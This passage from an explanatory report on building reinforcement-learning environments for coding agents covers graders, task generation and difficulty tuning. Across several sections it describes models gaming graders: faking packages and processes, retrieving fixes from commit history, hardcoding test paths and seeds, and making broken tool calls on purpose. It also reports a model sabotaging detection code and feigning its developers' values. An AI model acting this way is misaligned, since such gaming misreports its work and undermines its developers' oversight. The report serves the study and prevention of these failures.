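For the date library, the last file would delete the test for the year 2000. In its second role, the model receives the faulty library and the deleted test, which specifies what the code should do. To block familiar forms of reward hacking, the system restores the original test files before grading and deletes the project's history.

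Automatic checks reject a bug if it breaks too few tests. If the bug spans several files, the system checks that repairing each file alone makes at least one failing test pass, which shows that every file contributes to the fault. A failed attempt to fix a bug can become a new, more complex bug for the model to fix.

The reward for creating a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. An invalid bug earns −1, and a valid bug earns −0.8 if all attempts or none fix it. Otherwise the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, so a bug that one attempt in eight fixes earns 0.775 and one that half of them fix earns 0.1. Rewarding the model simply for valid bugs worked almost as well, probably because the model can learn little from a single success rate about how to write a better bug.

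The instructions for creating bugs had more effect. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model tended to change a single value, such as a 0 to a 1. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. Mixing those removals with reversals of past changes worked best, so even a model that sets its own problems benefited from a record of programmers' past mistakes.

The self-play model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a model trained in the same containers on human-written or human-selected problem statements and tests. A third model, which only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play, also did worse than the self-play model. The self-play model led even though its training tasks, unlike the benchmarks, did not describe problems in ordinary language.

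According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trains its commercial model to rebuild features that an agent has deleted from real codebases, much as in CodeMidas, and uses the existing tests to score the results. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, partly because the model was starting to solve most of its training problems.

### Rewriting slow games and simulators

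Coding agents can also convert an existing environment into a faster one. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) did this for four games and a simulated running robot. They did not test office software or coding tasks.

The new version has to behave like the old one, because a small error in the rules can distort thousands of later steps. The agent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, therefore worked through four levels of checking:

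1. It translated one component at a time and tested each alone.
2. It tested whether the components worked together.
3. It played 100 full episodes in both versions, with the same random numbers and the same actions. Observations, rewards and endings had to match at every step, within 0.001 for the robot.
4. The researchers trained a player in each version and tested it in both, to see whether it did equally well.

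If the code failed at any level, the agent had to repair it. The early levels mattered for the robot. The agent made 42 attempts with only the full-episode comparison and did not find errors such as a force with the wrong sign. With all the levels, it succeeded in five attempts for 82 cents.

| Environment | Agent cost, all revisions | Steps per second, before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
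| Running robot | $3.26 | 1.6 million → 1.66 million | 1.04× |
| Game Boy emulator | $0.43 | 9,900 → 14,500 | 1.5× |
| Pokémon card game | $4.98 | 23,000 → 153,000 | 6.6× |
| Pong | $0.05 | 854,000 → 35.5 million | 42× |
| Pokémon battles | about $6 | 681 → 15.2 million | about 22,000× |

The robot's figures are for simulation alone, compared with a version Google had already optimized by hand. The other figures are for speed during training. The very large gain for Pokémon battles came from replacing a server designed for human players with code that runs many thousands of battles at once on a graphics processor. The $6 figure was extrapolated from five of its roughly 30 modules.

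The agent wrote all the code, but people wrote the prompts and designed the structure of the tests, so human design knowledge directed the AI labour. When an early version applied rules from a different game, the tests caught the mistake, which a player of the card game would also have noticed.

The method works best when the same action always has the same effect and the environment's state has a fixed size, so software that depends on outside network services would need more work. The benefit is probably smaller for language models. The largest model in these experiments had 200 million parameters, and a model many times that size takes much longer to choose each action, so the simulator accounts for less of the total time.

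### Tasks from the use of a product

Open-source history records what programmers changed, but seldom what they would have asked a coding assistant to do. Companies that sell coding assistants have both the requests and the resulting changes. Cursor's tool Cursor Blame, for example, links lines of finished code to the conversation that produced them. In a training task, the user's request can serve as the prompt, the code before the change as the starting state, and the accepted change as the reference solution.

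Cursor uses such records, taken from its own engineers' sessions, for its internal test, CursorBench, according to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026). CursorBench is for evaluation, but Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar aim for training, which is to use a mix of tasks that reflects the product's most common uses and to give the model the same tools that customers' models have.

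Real requests tend to be shorter than GitHub reports and to require larger changes. CursorBench prompts have a median length of 390 characters, and their solutions change a median of 181 lines. Public benchmarks have medians of 1,185 to 3,055 characters and 7 to 10 lines. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one prompt that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, an engineer complains that a job is marked as failed even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the real cause is a build tool fault that preserves an old error between attempts, a combination that a designer would have trouble inventing.

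Short prompts make grading harder because several solutions may be acceptable, and the saved one is only the one the engineer kept. Users' reactions can provide a score without a reference solution. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor puts a model into service, turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model about every five hours. Compared with the existing model, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

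No one has to build an environment for this, since the model learns from customers' work, but the scoring can still encourage bad behaviour. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at the task. At another point, it asked unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

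### Consent, leaked answers and missing software

Cursor uses its own engineers' sessions for CursorBench, so it does not have to consider whether customers agreed. Consent is less straightforward for other records. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company does not train AI models on private code stored on its site. But from 24 April, it could train on individual users' exchanges with its Copilot assistant, including snippets of code from private repositories, unless those users opted out. Business accounts are exempt. The account holder decides whether to opt out, even if other people wrote the code.

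*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes collecting pull requests only from public repositories with permissive licences, which allow others to reuse the code. However, some of the changes in SWE-Universe date from 2021, when few contributors could have expected their repairs to become training tasks for AI agents, even if their licences allowed it.

Real software also contains answers to the tasks built from it. Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache and reconstructed another missing piece from compiled Java code. A cleanup step like the one in CodeMidas can remove such files, but it can't remove what a model has memorized. According to Cursor's report, OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. Some of the gains on that benchmark may therefore come partly from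 recall, although SWE-Universe excluded changes that overlapped with the benchmark's tests.

A model also earns full reward in training for a repair it remembers. Inserting a new fault may not prevent this, because the correct version of `is_leap` is still public. Karten and colleagues kept their original version of the card game private so that the coding agent could not have memorized it.

The tasks also come disproportionately from certain kinds of software. Python, JavaScript and TypeScript account for 47 per cent of SWE-Universe, while C and C++ together make up less than 5 per cent. The building model succeeded on 85 per cent of Python test cases but only 57.5 per cent of those in C and C++. SWE-smith considered only Python packages with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Large changes and projects with few tests drop out early, so the remaining tasks tend to be small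 repairs to well-maintained public code.

Training tasks made from existing software and records mostly leave out companies' private systems and most work outside programming. An accounting firm may have thousands of old spreadsheets and the requests that led to them, but like the files OpenAI asks contractors to upload, they rarely come with anything like a test suite. Someone who understands the accounts still has to decide which answers, besides the one in the spreadsheet, would be right.

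## Checking graders that an AI wrote

Accepting bad work trains the model to produce more of it, and rejecting good work discourages a correct approach. When an AI system writes thousands of graders, one misunderstanding can affect many of them, and nobody reads most of the code. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a single grader resistant to reward hacking.

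### False successes on hard tasks

Suppose a model solves a hard task in 1 per cent of its rollouts, and the grader accepts every correct solution and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. In 10,000 rollouts, the grader accepts all 100 correct solutions and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so 66 per cent of the 298 rewarded rollouts are wrong.

In general, if *s* is the share of rollouts that solve the task, *f* the share of wrong work that the grader accepts and *r* the share of correct work that it rejects, then:

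false share of rewards = *f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)*s*]

| Rollouts that solve the task | False share if the grader accepts 2% of wrong work | False share if it accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% |

A grader that is good enough for an easy task can therefore be useless for a hard one. If the grader also rejects a fifth of the correct solutions, the share of passes that are false rises from 66 to 71 per cent. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a lone pass in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, whether or not the solution is correct.

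### Why accepted errors can grow

A grader usually does less damage by rejecting correct solutions than by accepting wrong ones. If it rejects every correct solution, all the rollouts score zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it accepts only solutions that use a particular function name, the model learns to guess the name. When it accepts a wrong solution, the error grows, because the model generates its own training examples. The rewarded answer becomes more likely, appears in more rollouts and earns more rewards.

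*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes this process mathematically. Let *p* be the share of rollouts that the grader accepts and *q* the share of accepted rollouts that are false successes. Correct work then makes up *p*(1 − *q*) of all rollouts. Training pushes *p* up, whatever happens to *q*. If *p* rises from 30 to 40 per cent while *q* rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the average reward rises by a third, but correct work falls from 24 to 20 per cent of rollouts.

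False successes contribute to each update in proportion to their number, so they push *q* up, and do so more strongly as *q* grows. However, the same update may also favour correct answers over false successes. If this effect is strong enough, *q* falls, so a leaky grader doesn't always ruin a model.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect false successes from the training record alone. The record would contain the same rollouts and scores whether all the accepted answers were correct or half of them were wrong. Detecting false successes requires outside evidence, such as stronger tests or an expert's verdict on a sample. The proof assumes that the grader never rejects correct work.

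Two experiments from 2026 gave different answers about how much leaky tests matter. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a small Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with about 100 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang planned the main analysis in advance. After 400 training steps, the version with more tests was only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks. False successes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

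*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with a four-billion-parameter model trained on 4,889 tasks from real software projects. With strengthened tests, the model scored 59.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps. With the original tests, it scored no higher than 55.5 per cent within 350 steps. The model appeared to master more of its training tasks with the original tests, but less of what it learned carried over to the benchmark.

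In a separate run, Liu and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model in containers that still held each project's later history. The model looked beyond the starting version of the code in about 5 per cent of rollouts at step 10 and in 99 per cent by step 200. Looking up the fix works on almost every task of this kind, so rewarding it on one task makes the model more likely to do it on all the others. An ordinary bug in one short program earns the model nothing on other tasks, which is probably part of why Zhang's false successes did not spread.

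### Reference solutions and deliberate failures

The easiest way to check an AI-written test is to run it on the reference solution, which should pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write tests that would block known wrong repairs. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference solution. Some of these imported code from the wrong place, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

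A grader can pass this check and still reject other correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the prompt never mentions, so many valid repairs fail. In another task, the prompt describes one bug but the tests cover three. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. Tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to be faulty, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

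A blind solve, in which another person or model attempts the task from the prompt alone, can expose this kind of fault. A reviewer then looks at any sensible solution that the grader rejected. The blind solver may still choose the same approach as the reference solution, so several attempts are better than one.

The next check is to submit an empty solution, which the grader should fail. This exposes tasks that pass before anyone has done any work, as one SWE-bench Verified task did when Liu and colleagues tested it, but little else. The builder can learn much more by submitting a deliberately wrong solution.

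Liu and colleagues began with 21,099 published coding tasks and removed 15 per cent because the tests did not run properly or did not agree with the reference solution. An AI agent then wrote plausible but wrong repairs for the remaining 17,861. On 5,351 of them, or 30 per cent, a wrong repair earned full reward. One task was to make a documentation tool search folders for files. The wrong repair made the tool look only for the two file extensions in the example and ignore the user's settings.

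Some of the weak tests contained simple mistakes. One used `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, apparently to check that a list had one entry. In Python's testing library, the second value there is only an error message, so the test passes for any list that isn't empty. An AI agent replaced it with a comparison against the exact expected contents. The agent produced stronger tests for 92 per cent of the weak tasks, and the reference solution still passed all of these tests. The later training gains suggest that many of these repairs were sound, although Liu and colleagues confirmed that the new tests rejected a specific shortcut on only a small number of tasks.

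Deliberate errors can also test graders for scientific work. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 science tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by scaling values, shuffling rows or adding noise. Five graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it accepted results in which the key locations were not numbers. Rajan could repair four of the graders without an expert. The fifth accepted a map whose values were 34 per cent too high, and repairing that grader required a scientist to decide how much error a reasonable method might produce.

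### Final-state checks

Many office tasks have a grader that inspects the database after the model finishes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested two sets of these graders by changing one thing in a correct run. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena uses the business software ServiceNow.

The graders were good at checking whether the model had done what the user asked. AppWorld's graders rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. They were worse at checking that nothing else had changed. One task asks the model to request money from three colleagues who have not paid for dinner. The grader accepted a run that sent one of the requests twice, because it matched requests to people without counting the requests. The same fault affected all three versions of this task and three versions of another that adds songs to a queue.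 With a count added, the graders caught all six duplicates and still accepted the correct runs.

WorkArena relied on a script in the web page to detect changes to other fields. Submitting the form loaded a new page, which erased the script's record. When the grader ran once after submission, it accepted all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field.

Agents make similar errors in practice. In AppWorld's published records, 29 failed runs issued the same payment request twice. Training with the faulty grader would not discourage this, since a run with a duplicate payment scores the same as a correct one. The invented grader for the Harbour Street clinic in the earlier example checks that other appointments stay the same, but it would miss a second confirmation message to the patient. Abrich read the graders' code before choosing what to change, so the counts do not show how common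 such faults are.

### Strong models and leaked answers

AutoEnv's reliability check compares strong and weak models. This comparison can expose nearly random rewards, but it misleads the builder when the stronger model is also better at cheating.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* shows how large this effect can be. Jain's team at Cursor ran models on SWE-bench Pro with and without access to the internet and each project's later history. With both blocked, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point. The newer Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7 to 54.0. Anyone who compared only the original scores would have mistaken some of the newer models' skill at finding answers for skill at programming.

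Reading high-scoring rollouts shows whether the agent worked out the fix or looked it up. Jain's team had an AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's rollouts without telling it which had passed. The auditor concluded that in 63 per cent of the successful ones, the model had retrieved the known fix. In most of these it had found the fix on the public web, and in others it had searched the project's history for the later commit (a saved change) that repaired the bug. In one case, the agent noticed that the installed copy of a program no longer had the bug, inferred that someone had already fixed it and looked for the fix.

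Other teams found the same leak. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes containers in which a cleanup step removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After the researchers removed those commits from every project, none of eight models scored higher than before, and Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after catching models copying solutions from commit histories.

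Deleting the history before a rollout prevents this, but the deletion can fail without an error message. Liu and colleagues discovered 240 steps into one run that the history had not been deleted. They now check that no branches or links to other copies of the project remain, rather than assuming the cleanup command worked.

Reading rollouts works best when cheating leaves an obvious trace, such as a search for the fix. It is much less effective at catching a wrong repair that looks like an honest attempt, because the reader has to understand the program well enough to notice what the tests left out.

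### A second model that searches for shortcuts

Builders can test a grader by asking another model to cheat it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16 per cent), even though they could not see the graders. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a fake process, and replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected text.

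Blocking one of these tricks would leave the other two, so the researchers repeat the search after each repair:

1. A "hacker" model tries to pass the task without solving it. In most of their experiments, it can read the grader's code.
2. A "fixer" model changes the grader to reject the trick.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the system discards the repair.

The solver prevents the fixer from making the grader too strict. To save time on KernelBench, a set of tasks about writing fast code for graphics processors, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of a solver model. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, and nothing caught the mistake because the reference solution did not use that method.

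Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the method by moving the grader to a separate sandbox that receives only the model's finished files. A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the hardening, and stronger models then attacked 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Success before hardening | Success after hardening |
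|---|---|---|
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with a list of known tricks | 95.4% | 5.2% |
| Cheating after reading the grader | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| Honest work | 93.1% | 91.2% |

Weaker models can therefore help protect environments for stronger ones, at least when the stronger model can't see the grader. The 63 per cent in the third row means many faults remained. A model in training normally can't read the grader either, but it makes very many attempts and may find some of the same faults by chance.

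The number of faults such a search finds depends on which model is attacking. Rajan tested 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong repairs that passed on 22.4 per cent of them, while the newer Sonnet 5.5 found them on an average of 57.8 per cent. Some apparent exploits were correct repairs. When Rajan did not show Sonnet 5.5 part of the reference solution, 31 per cent of its passing attacks were the reference repair itself. An audit that counts every passing attack as a fault will therefore overstate how many faults the graders have.

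Researchers can measure cheating more cleanly by planting loopholes themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) puts known shortcuts in the environment and records any attempt to use them, so nobody has to judge what the model was doing. This method shows how readily a model cheats, but it can't find loopholes that a builder left by accident.

### Faults in published tasks and training data

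Most audits examine benchmarks because companies keep their training environments private. Rajan also examined published collections of successful rollouts that developers use to train coding models. For each collection, a model wrote small programs to compare the rollouts' repairs with the reference solutions on inputs described in the bug reports. Where the results differed, another model decided whether the repair was wrong or merely different. For the benchmarks, Sonnet 5.5 tried to pass each task with a wrong solution.

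| Material | Number checked | Wrong or hackable |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith rollouts | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym rollouts | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces rollouts | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks | 100 | 23 (23%) |
| DeepSWE tasks | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |

The rates for rollouts and tasks measure different things, because a task counts as hackable if one attack succeeds, even if ordinary models rarely make that mistake. The SWE-smith and R2E-Gym checks left out repairs identical to the reference solution, so the rate for all rollouts would be somewhat lower. The judging models disagreed about some cases, so the SWE-smith rate ranges from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent depending on which verdicts are counted.

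Several of the wrong repairs in SWE-smith are hard to explain as honest mistakes. One checked for the exact path the test used and treated it as a special case. Another checked for the test's random number seeds and returned the answers from a hardcoded table. A further search brought the number of confirmed wrong repairs to 324, and Rajan's system wrote tests that catch 290 of them.

### Rubrics and judging models

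A rubric's score is usually the weighted share of its criteria that the judging model considers met. A rubric for the clause limiting a supplier's liability might have four equally weighted criteria: the clause states a maximum amount, lists its exceptions, uses defined terms consistently and leaves the cap with some practical effect. The clause whose exception defeats the cap would fail only the last criterion and score 0.75, higher than an untidy but usable draft that meets only two. The designer can prevent this by giving a score of zero to any clause that fails the last criterion.

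Most of the checks for software also work for contract clauses. The builder can submit a clause that a lawyer has approved, an empty one and several with deliberate faults, and score each more than once to see whether the judge is consistent. A second model can try to write a worthless clause that scores well. But the builder has no similar way to settle disputes over a score, because nobody can run a contract to see whether it works.

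Software tasks give some idea of how often judging models are wrong, because a computer can check their answers. Rajan used a model to judge whether new tests would block particular wrong repairs, and its answer was yes in 92 cases. Running the code could settle 61 of these, and the model was wrong in 30. In the first round, it classed seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but only one was. The same error rate could go unnoticed in legal or medical work, where running code can't settle the answer.

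Zhang cites one study in which judging models recognized blatant reward hacking well, and another in which models exploited rubrics more and more as training continued. A judge that assesses a single obvious case correctly may therefore still be a poor source of rewards for thousands of rollouts, because training reinforces outputs that the judge wrongly rewards.

### Shared mistakes and human review

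Using the same model as builder and checker weakens all of these methods. Suppose Harbour Street has a free slot on 15 March and the user wants the first appointment "after 15 March". If the model that writes the task interprets this as including the 15th, its reference solution will choose that slot and its grader will require it, so a model that correctly chooses a later date will get no reward. The reference solution still passes and the empty submission still fails. A second copy of the model finds nothing wrong because it interprets the phrase the same way.

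Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of faults will together miss only 4 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20 per cent if they always miss the same faults. In a small exploratory test, Zhang found that two leading models were poor at recognizing that their own programs were wrong when those programs had passed the tests. However, the evidence on whether models favour their own work is mixed, and Zhang could not settle the question. Using a different company's model as the checker should help, though models trained on much of the same text may still share some misunderstandings.

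People find faults that automated reviewers miss. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents and a researcher reviewed suspicious tasks from the 731 in SWE-bench Pro, and five engineers independently reviewed each of those tasks. The agents' process identified 200 broken tasks and the engineers 249. The largest difference was in tests that accept incomplete work, the error most likely to grow during training. The engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents' process in 4.1 per cent. OpenAI concluded that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

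Human reviewers can also apply standards that no test checks. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them.

However, people miss faults too. Engineers had already spent 404 hours repairing the version of SWE-bench Pro that Rajan audited, and Sonnet 5.5 still found ways to cheat on 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled. Reviewing every task by hand would also give up much of the advantage of automated building. Reviewers can at least estimate the rate of false successes by reading a random sample of rewarded rollouts. If they read 200 and find 10 false ones, the rate is probably between about 3 and 9 per cent. A fault that affects one task in a thousand would probably not appear in the sample.

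### How reward hacking can spread

A model that learns to cheat in training may also behave badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, partly by training it on documents that described them. They then trained the model with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick made the test program stop early and report success before any test could fail.

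At about the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave on tests unrelated to the coding tasks, although nobody had trained it to do so. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

After standard safety training with chat conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Surprisingly, it also helped to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers believe that a model normally associates cheating with other bad conduct, and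 that permission weakens the association.

The experiment made cheating more likely than usual, because the researchers chose vulnerable environments and taught the model the tricks. It also doesn't show that every faulty grader has this effect. Zhang points out that when weak tests accept an ordinary bug, the model hasn't done anything resembling deliberate cheating. Nobody has yet shown that rewarding such bugs leads to wider misbehaviour.

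Later research suggests that cheating is hard to remove once a model has learned it. In one experiment that Zhang describes, accurate rewards reduced cheating to 3 per cent of attempts, but the model kept the ability to cheat. Moya and colleagues cite another experiment in which RL amplified cheating that a model had learned earlier by imitating examples. The SWE-smith repairs that detect their own tests are therefore more worrying, because a developer might train a model on them before RL begins. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

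## Keeping tasks at the right difficulty

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails, even if the task's grader is sound. As the model improves, it begins to pass once-useful tasks every time, so a fixed set of tasks gradually becomes less useful for training.

### The arithmetic of pass rates

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the model passes a share *p* of its rollouts. The average score is *p*. A pass lies 1 − *p* from that average and a failure lies *p* from it, so the variance is:

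*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance is largest at a pass rate of 50 per cent and zero at 0 and 100 per cent. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, proved for a simplified form of RL that the average squared size of an update is proportional to this variance, within constant bounds. GRPO's division by the standard deviation offsets some of the effect in lopsided groups, but not in groups with identical scores, which are common near either end of the range:

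| Pass rate | Variance | Chance that 16 rollouts include both a pass and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.0196 | 28% |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 56% |
| 30% | 0.21 | 99.7% |
| 50% | 0.25 | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 81% |
| 98% | 0.0196 | 28% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These rules are roughly equivalent. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, a model has about a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of at least one success in 64 rollouts, and about a 92 per cent chance in 128. A builder who stops after 64 failures will therefore discard about a quarter of the tasks that the model can solve 2 per cent of the time.

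The first success matters because it suggests the task is possible. A task that nobody has passed may be impossible, or a faulty grader may be rejecting good work. One founder would accept a pass rate of zero only after another person had solved the task blind.

Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, so that the hardest become learnable as the model improves, and perhaps dropping a task once its pass rate reaches around 70 per cent. The model can still learn plenty from a task at that point, because the variance is the same at 70 per cent as at 30. The interviewee probably suggested dropping it because the model will soon master it anyway, and the computing power could go to a harder task.

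### Raising a numerical setting

The simplest way to keep tasks at the right difficulty as a model improves is to build a difficulty setting into the environment. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) does this for 400 environments covering puzzles, mathematics and algorithms. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and the list gets about 10 per cent longer at each level. A program generates the problems and checks the answers, so the supply never runs out.

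Each environment has a lowest level ℓ and a highest level *h*, which both start at 0. The update rule works like this:

1. For each new problem, choose a level at random between ℓ and *h*.
2. Count the correct rollouts and the total rollouts at level *h*.
3. Once the total reaches a minimum, by default eight times the number of rollouts per problem, calculate the accuracy. If it is at least 90 per cent, raise *h* by 1. Reset both counts in either case.
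4. If the range now covers more than four levels, set ℓ to *h* − 3.

With 16 rollouts per problem, for example, the check happens after 128 attempts at the highest level. If the sorting environment uses levels 4 to 7 and the model gets at least 116 of the 128 right at level 7, the range moves to levels 5 to 8 and never moves back down.

Fixed difficulty ranges did worse for two reasons. When the sorting environment offered only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered them and had nothing left to learn. When it offered levels 0 to 100, few of the problems were at a useful difficulty. A person could tune the range for one environment, but the right range varies between environments. After 400 training steps on 256 environments, the highest level reached in each ranged from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 for every environment covered all of these levels but still produced worse results for each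 of the four models tested.

For the main experiment, Zeng and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training it on the 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. The two runs used different problems as well as different ways of choosing them, so the whole difference can't be attributed to adaptation. In a separate test, increasing the number of training environments from 1 to 4, 16 and 256 improved performance at each step on 50 environments the models had never seen.

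People built all 400 environments. The researchers had tried using leading models, but found it hard to get unambiguous prompts, reliable problem generators and graders that could handle varied answers. The models also struggled to invent problems that are easier to check than to solve. For example, one human-built environment generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate, so the grader can check the answer without integrating. The results support using varied tasks and adaptive difficulty, but they aren't evidence that AI can build the environments.

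### Writing new tasks near a 50 per cent pass rate

Office tasks rarely have a number that can be raised to make them harder. At the Harbour Street clinic, a builder could add doctors or fill more slots, but a longer timetable may only make the model search for longer. A language model can instead write new tasks and use the results to find which ones are at the right difficulty.

GenEnv uses one model to write and simulate tasks and another, the agent, to attempt them. The agent tries a batch of *n* variations and succeeds on *k*, for a success rate of *p̂* = *k*/*n*. The task writer's reward is:

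exp(−β(*p̂* − 0.5)²)

This reward equals 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and falls symmetrically as the success rate moves away from 50%, with β controlling how steeply. The writer then trains on its own tasks, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. Its training excludes batches where the agent's success rate is more than 10 percentage points from the 50% target.

The agent initially succeeded on 13.8 per cent of the generated tasks, but its success rate stayed between about 40 and 60 per cent for most of training. Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 137 to 204 tokens. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign that the tasks were getting harder, though a longer answer doesn't always mean a harder problem.

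An agent with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. Its score on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, rose from 14.2 to 54.5 per cent, while its score for planning trips rose only from 14.3 to 16.6. The ALFWorld tests examined one decision at a time, so the gain doesn't show that the agent could complete whole household tasks. These gains are also measured against the untrained agent, so they don't separate the benefit of targeting from the benefit of any training.

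Two other comparisons are better evidence about targeting. GenEnv outperformed a version whose task writer received no training by 12.3 per cent. It also scored 45.8 per cent on a validation set, compared with 43.8 per cent for an agent trained on about 3.3 times as much synthetic data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. The second difference is small, but it suggests that well-targeted tasks from a weak model can be as useful as a larger, untargeted collection from a strong one.

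### Reshaping tasks around a model's weaknesses

A pass rate shows that a task is too easy without showing what the model still does badly. In *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project by Google Cloud AI Research and two universities, an AI designer read the model's rollouts and modified existing tasks to target the weaknesses it found. The modifications sit between the model and the environment, so the original program and its human-built grader stay the same.

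One ALFWorld task is to put a clean mug on the desk. The designer can change the starting state, either by hiding the mug in a closed drawer to make the task harder or by cleaning it in advance to make the task easier. It can also change the rules, for example by cutting the description of the room to two sentences. A person can make a third kind of change by joining the task to another, such as heating a potato, and requiring the model to finish both.

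The designer watches five rollouts of the original task, writes a modification and tests it on five new rollouts. It then accepts, revises or rejects the modification, with up to five rounds of revision. It is told that an impossible task is as useless as a trivial one. In a test on 100 ALFWorld tasks, the model initially solved most tasks either every time or never. With the modifications, the share of tasks with pass rates between 40 and 60 per cent rose from 6 to 80 per cent.

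For most of the experiments, nobody changed the model's weights. A language model turned the rollouts into short pieces of written advice, and the model being tested could consult them. A smaller set of experiments used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores below are percentages on unmodified tasks kept out of training:

| Method | Test | Original tasks | Reshaped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
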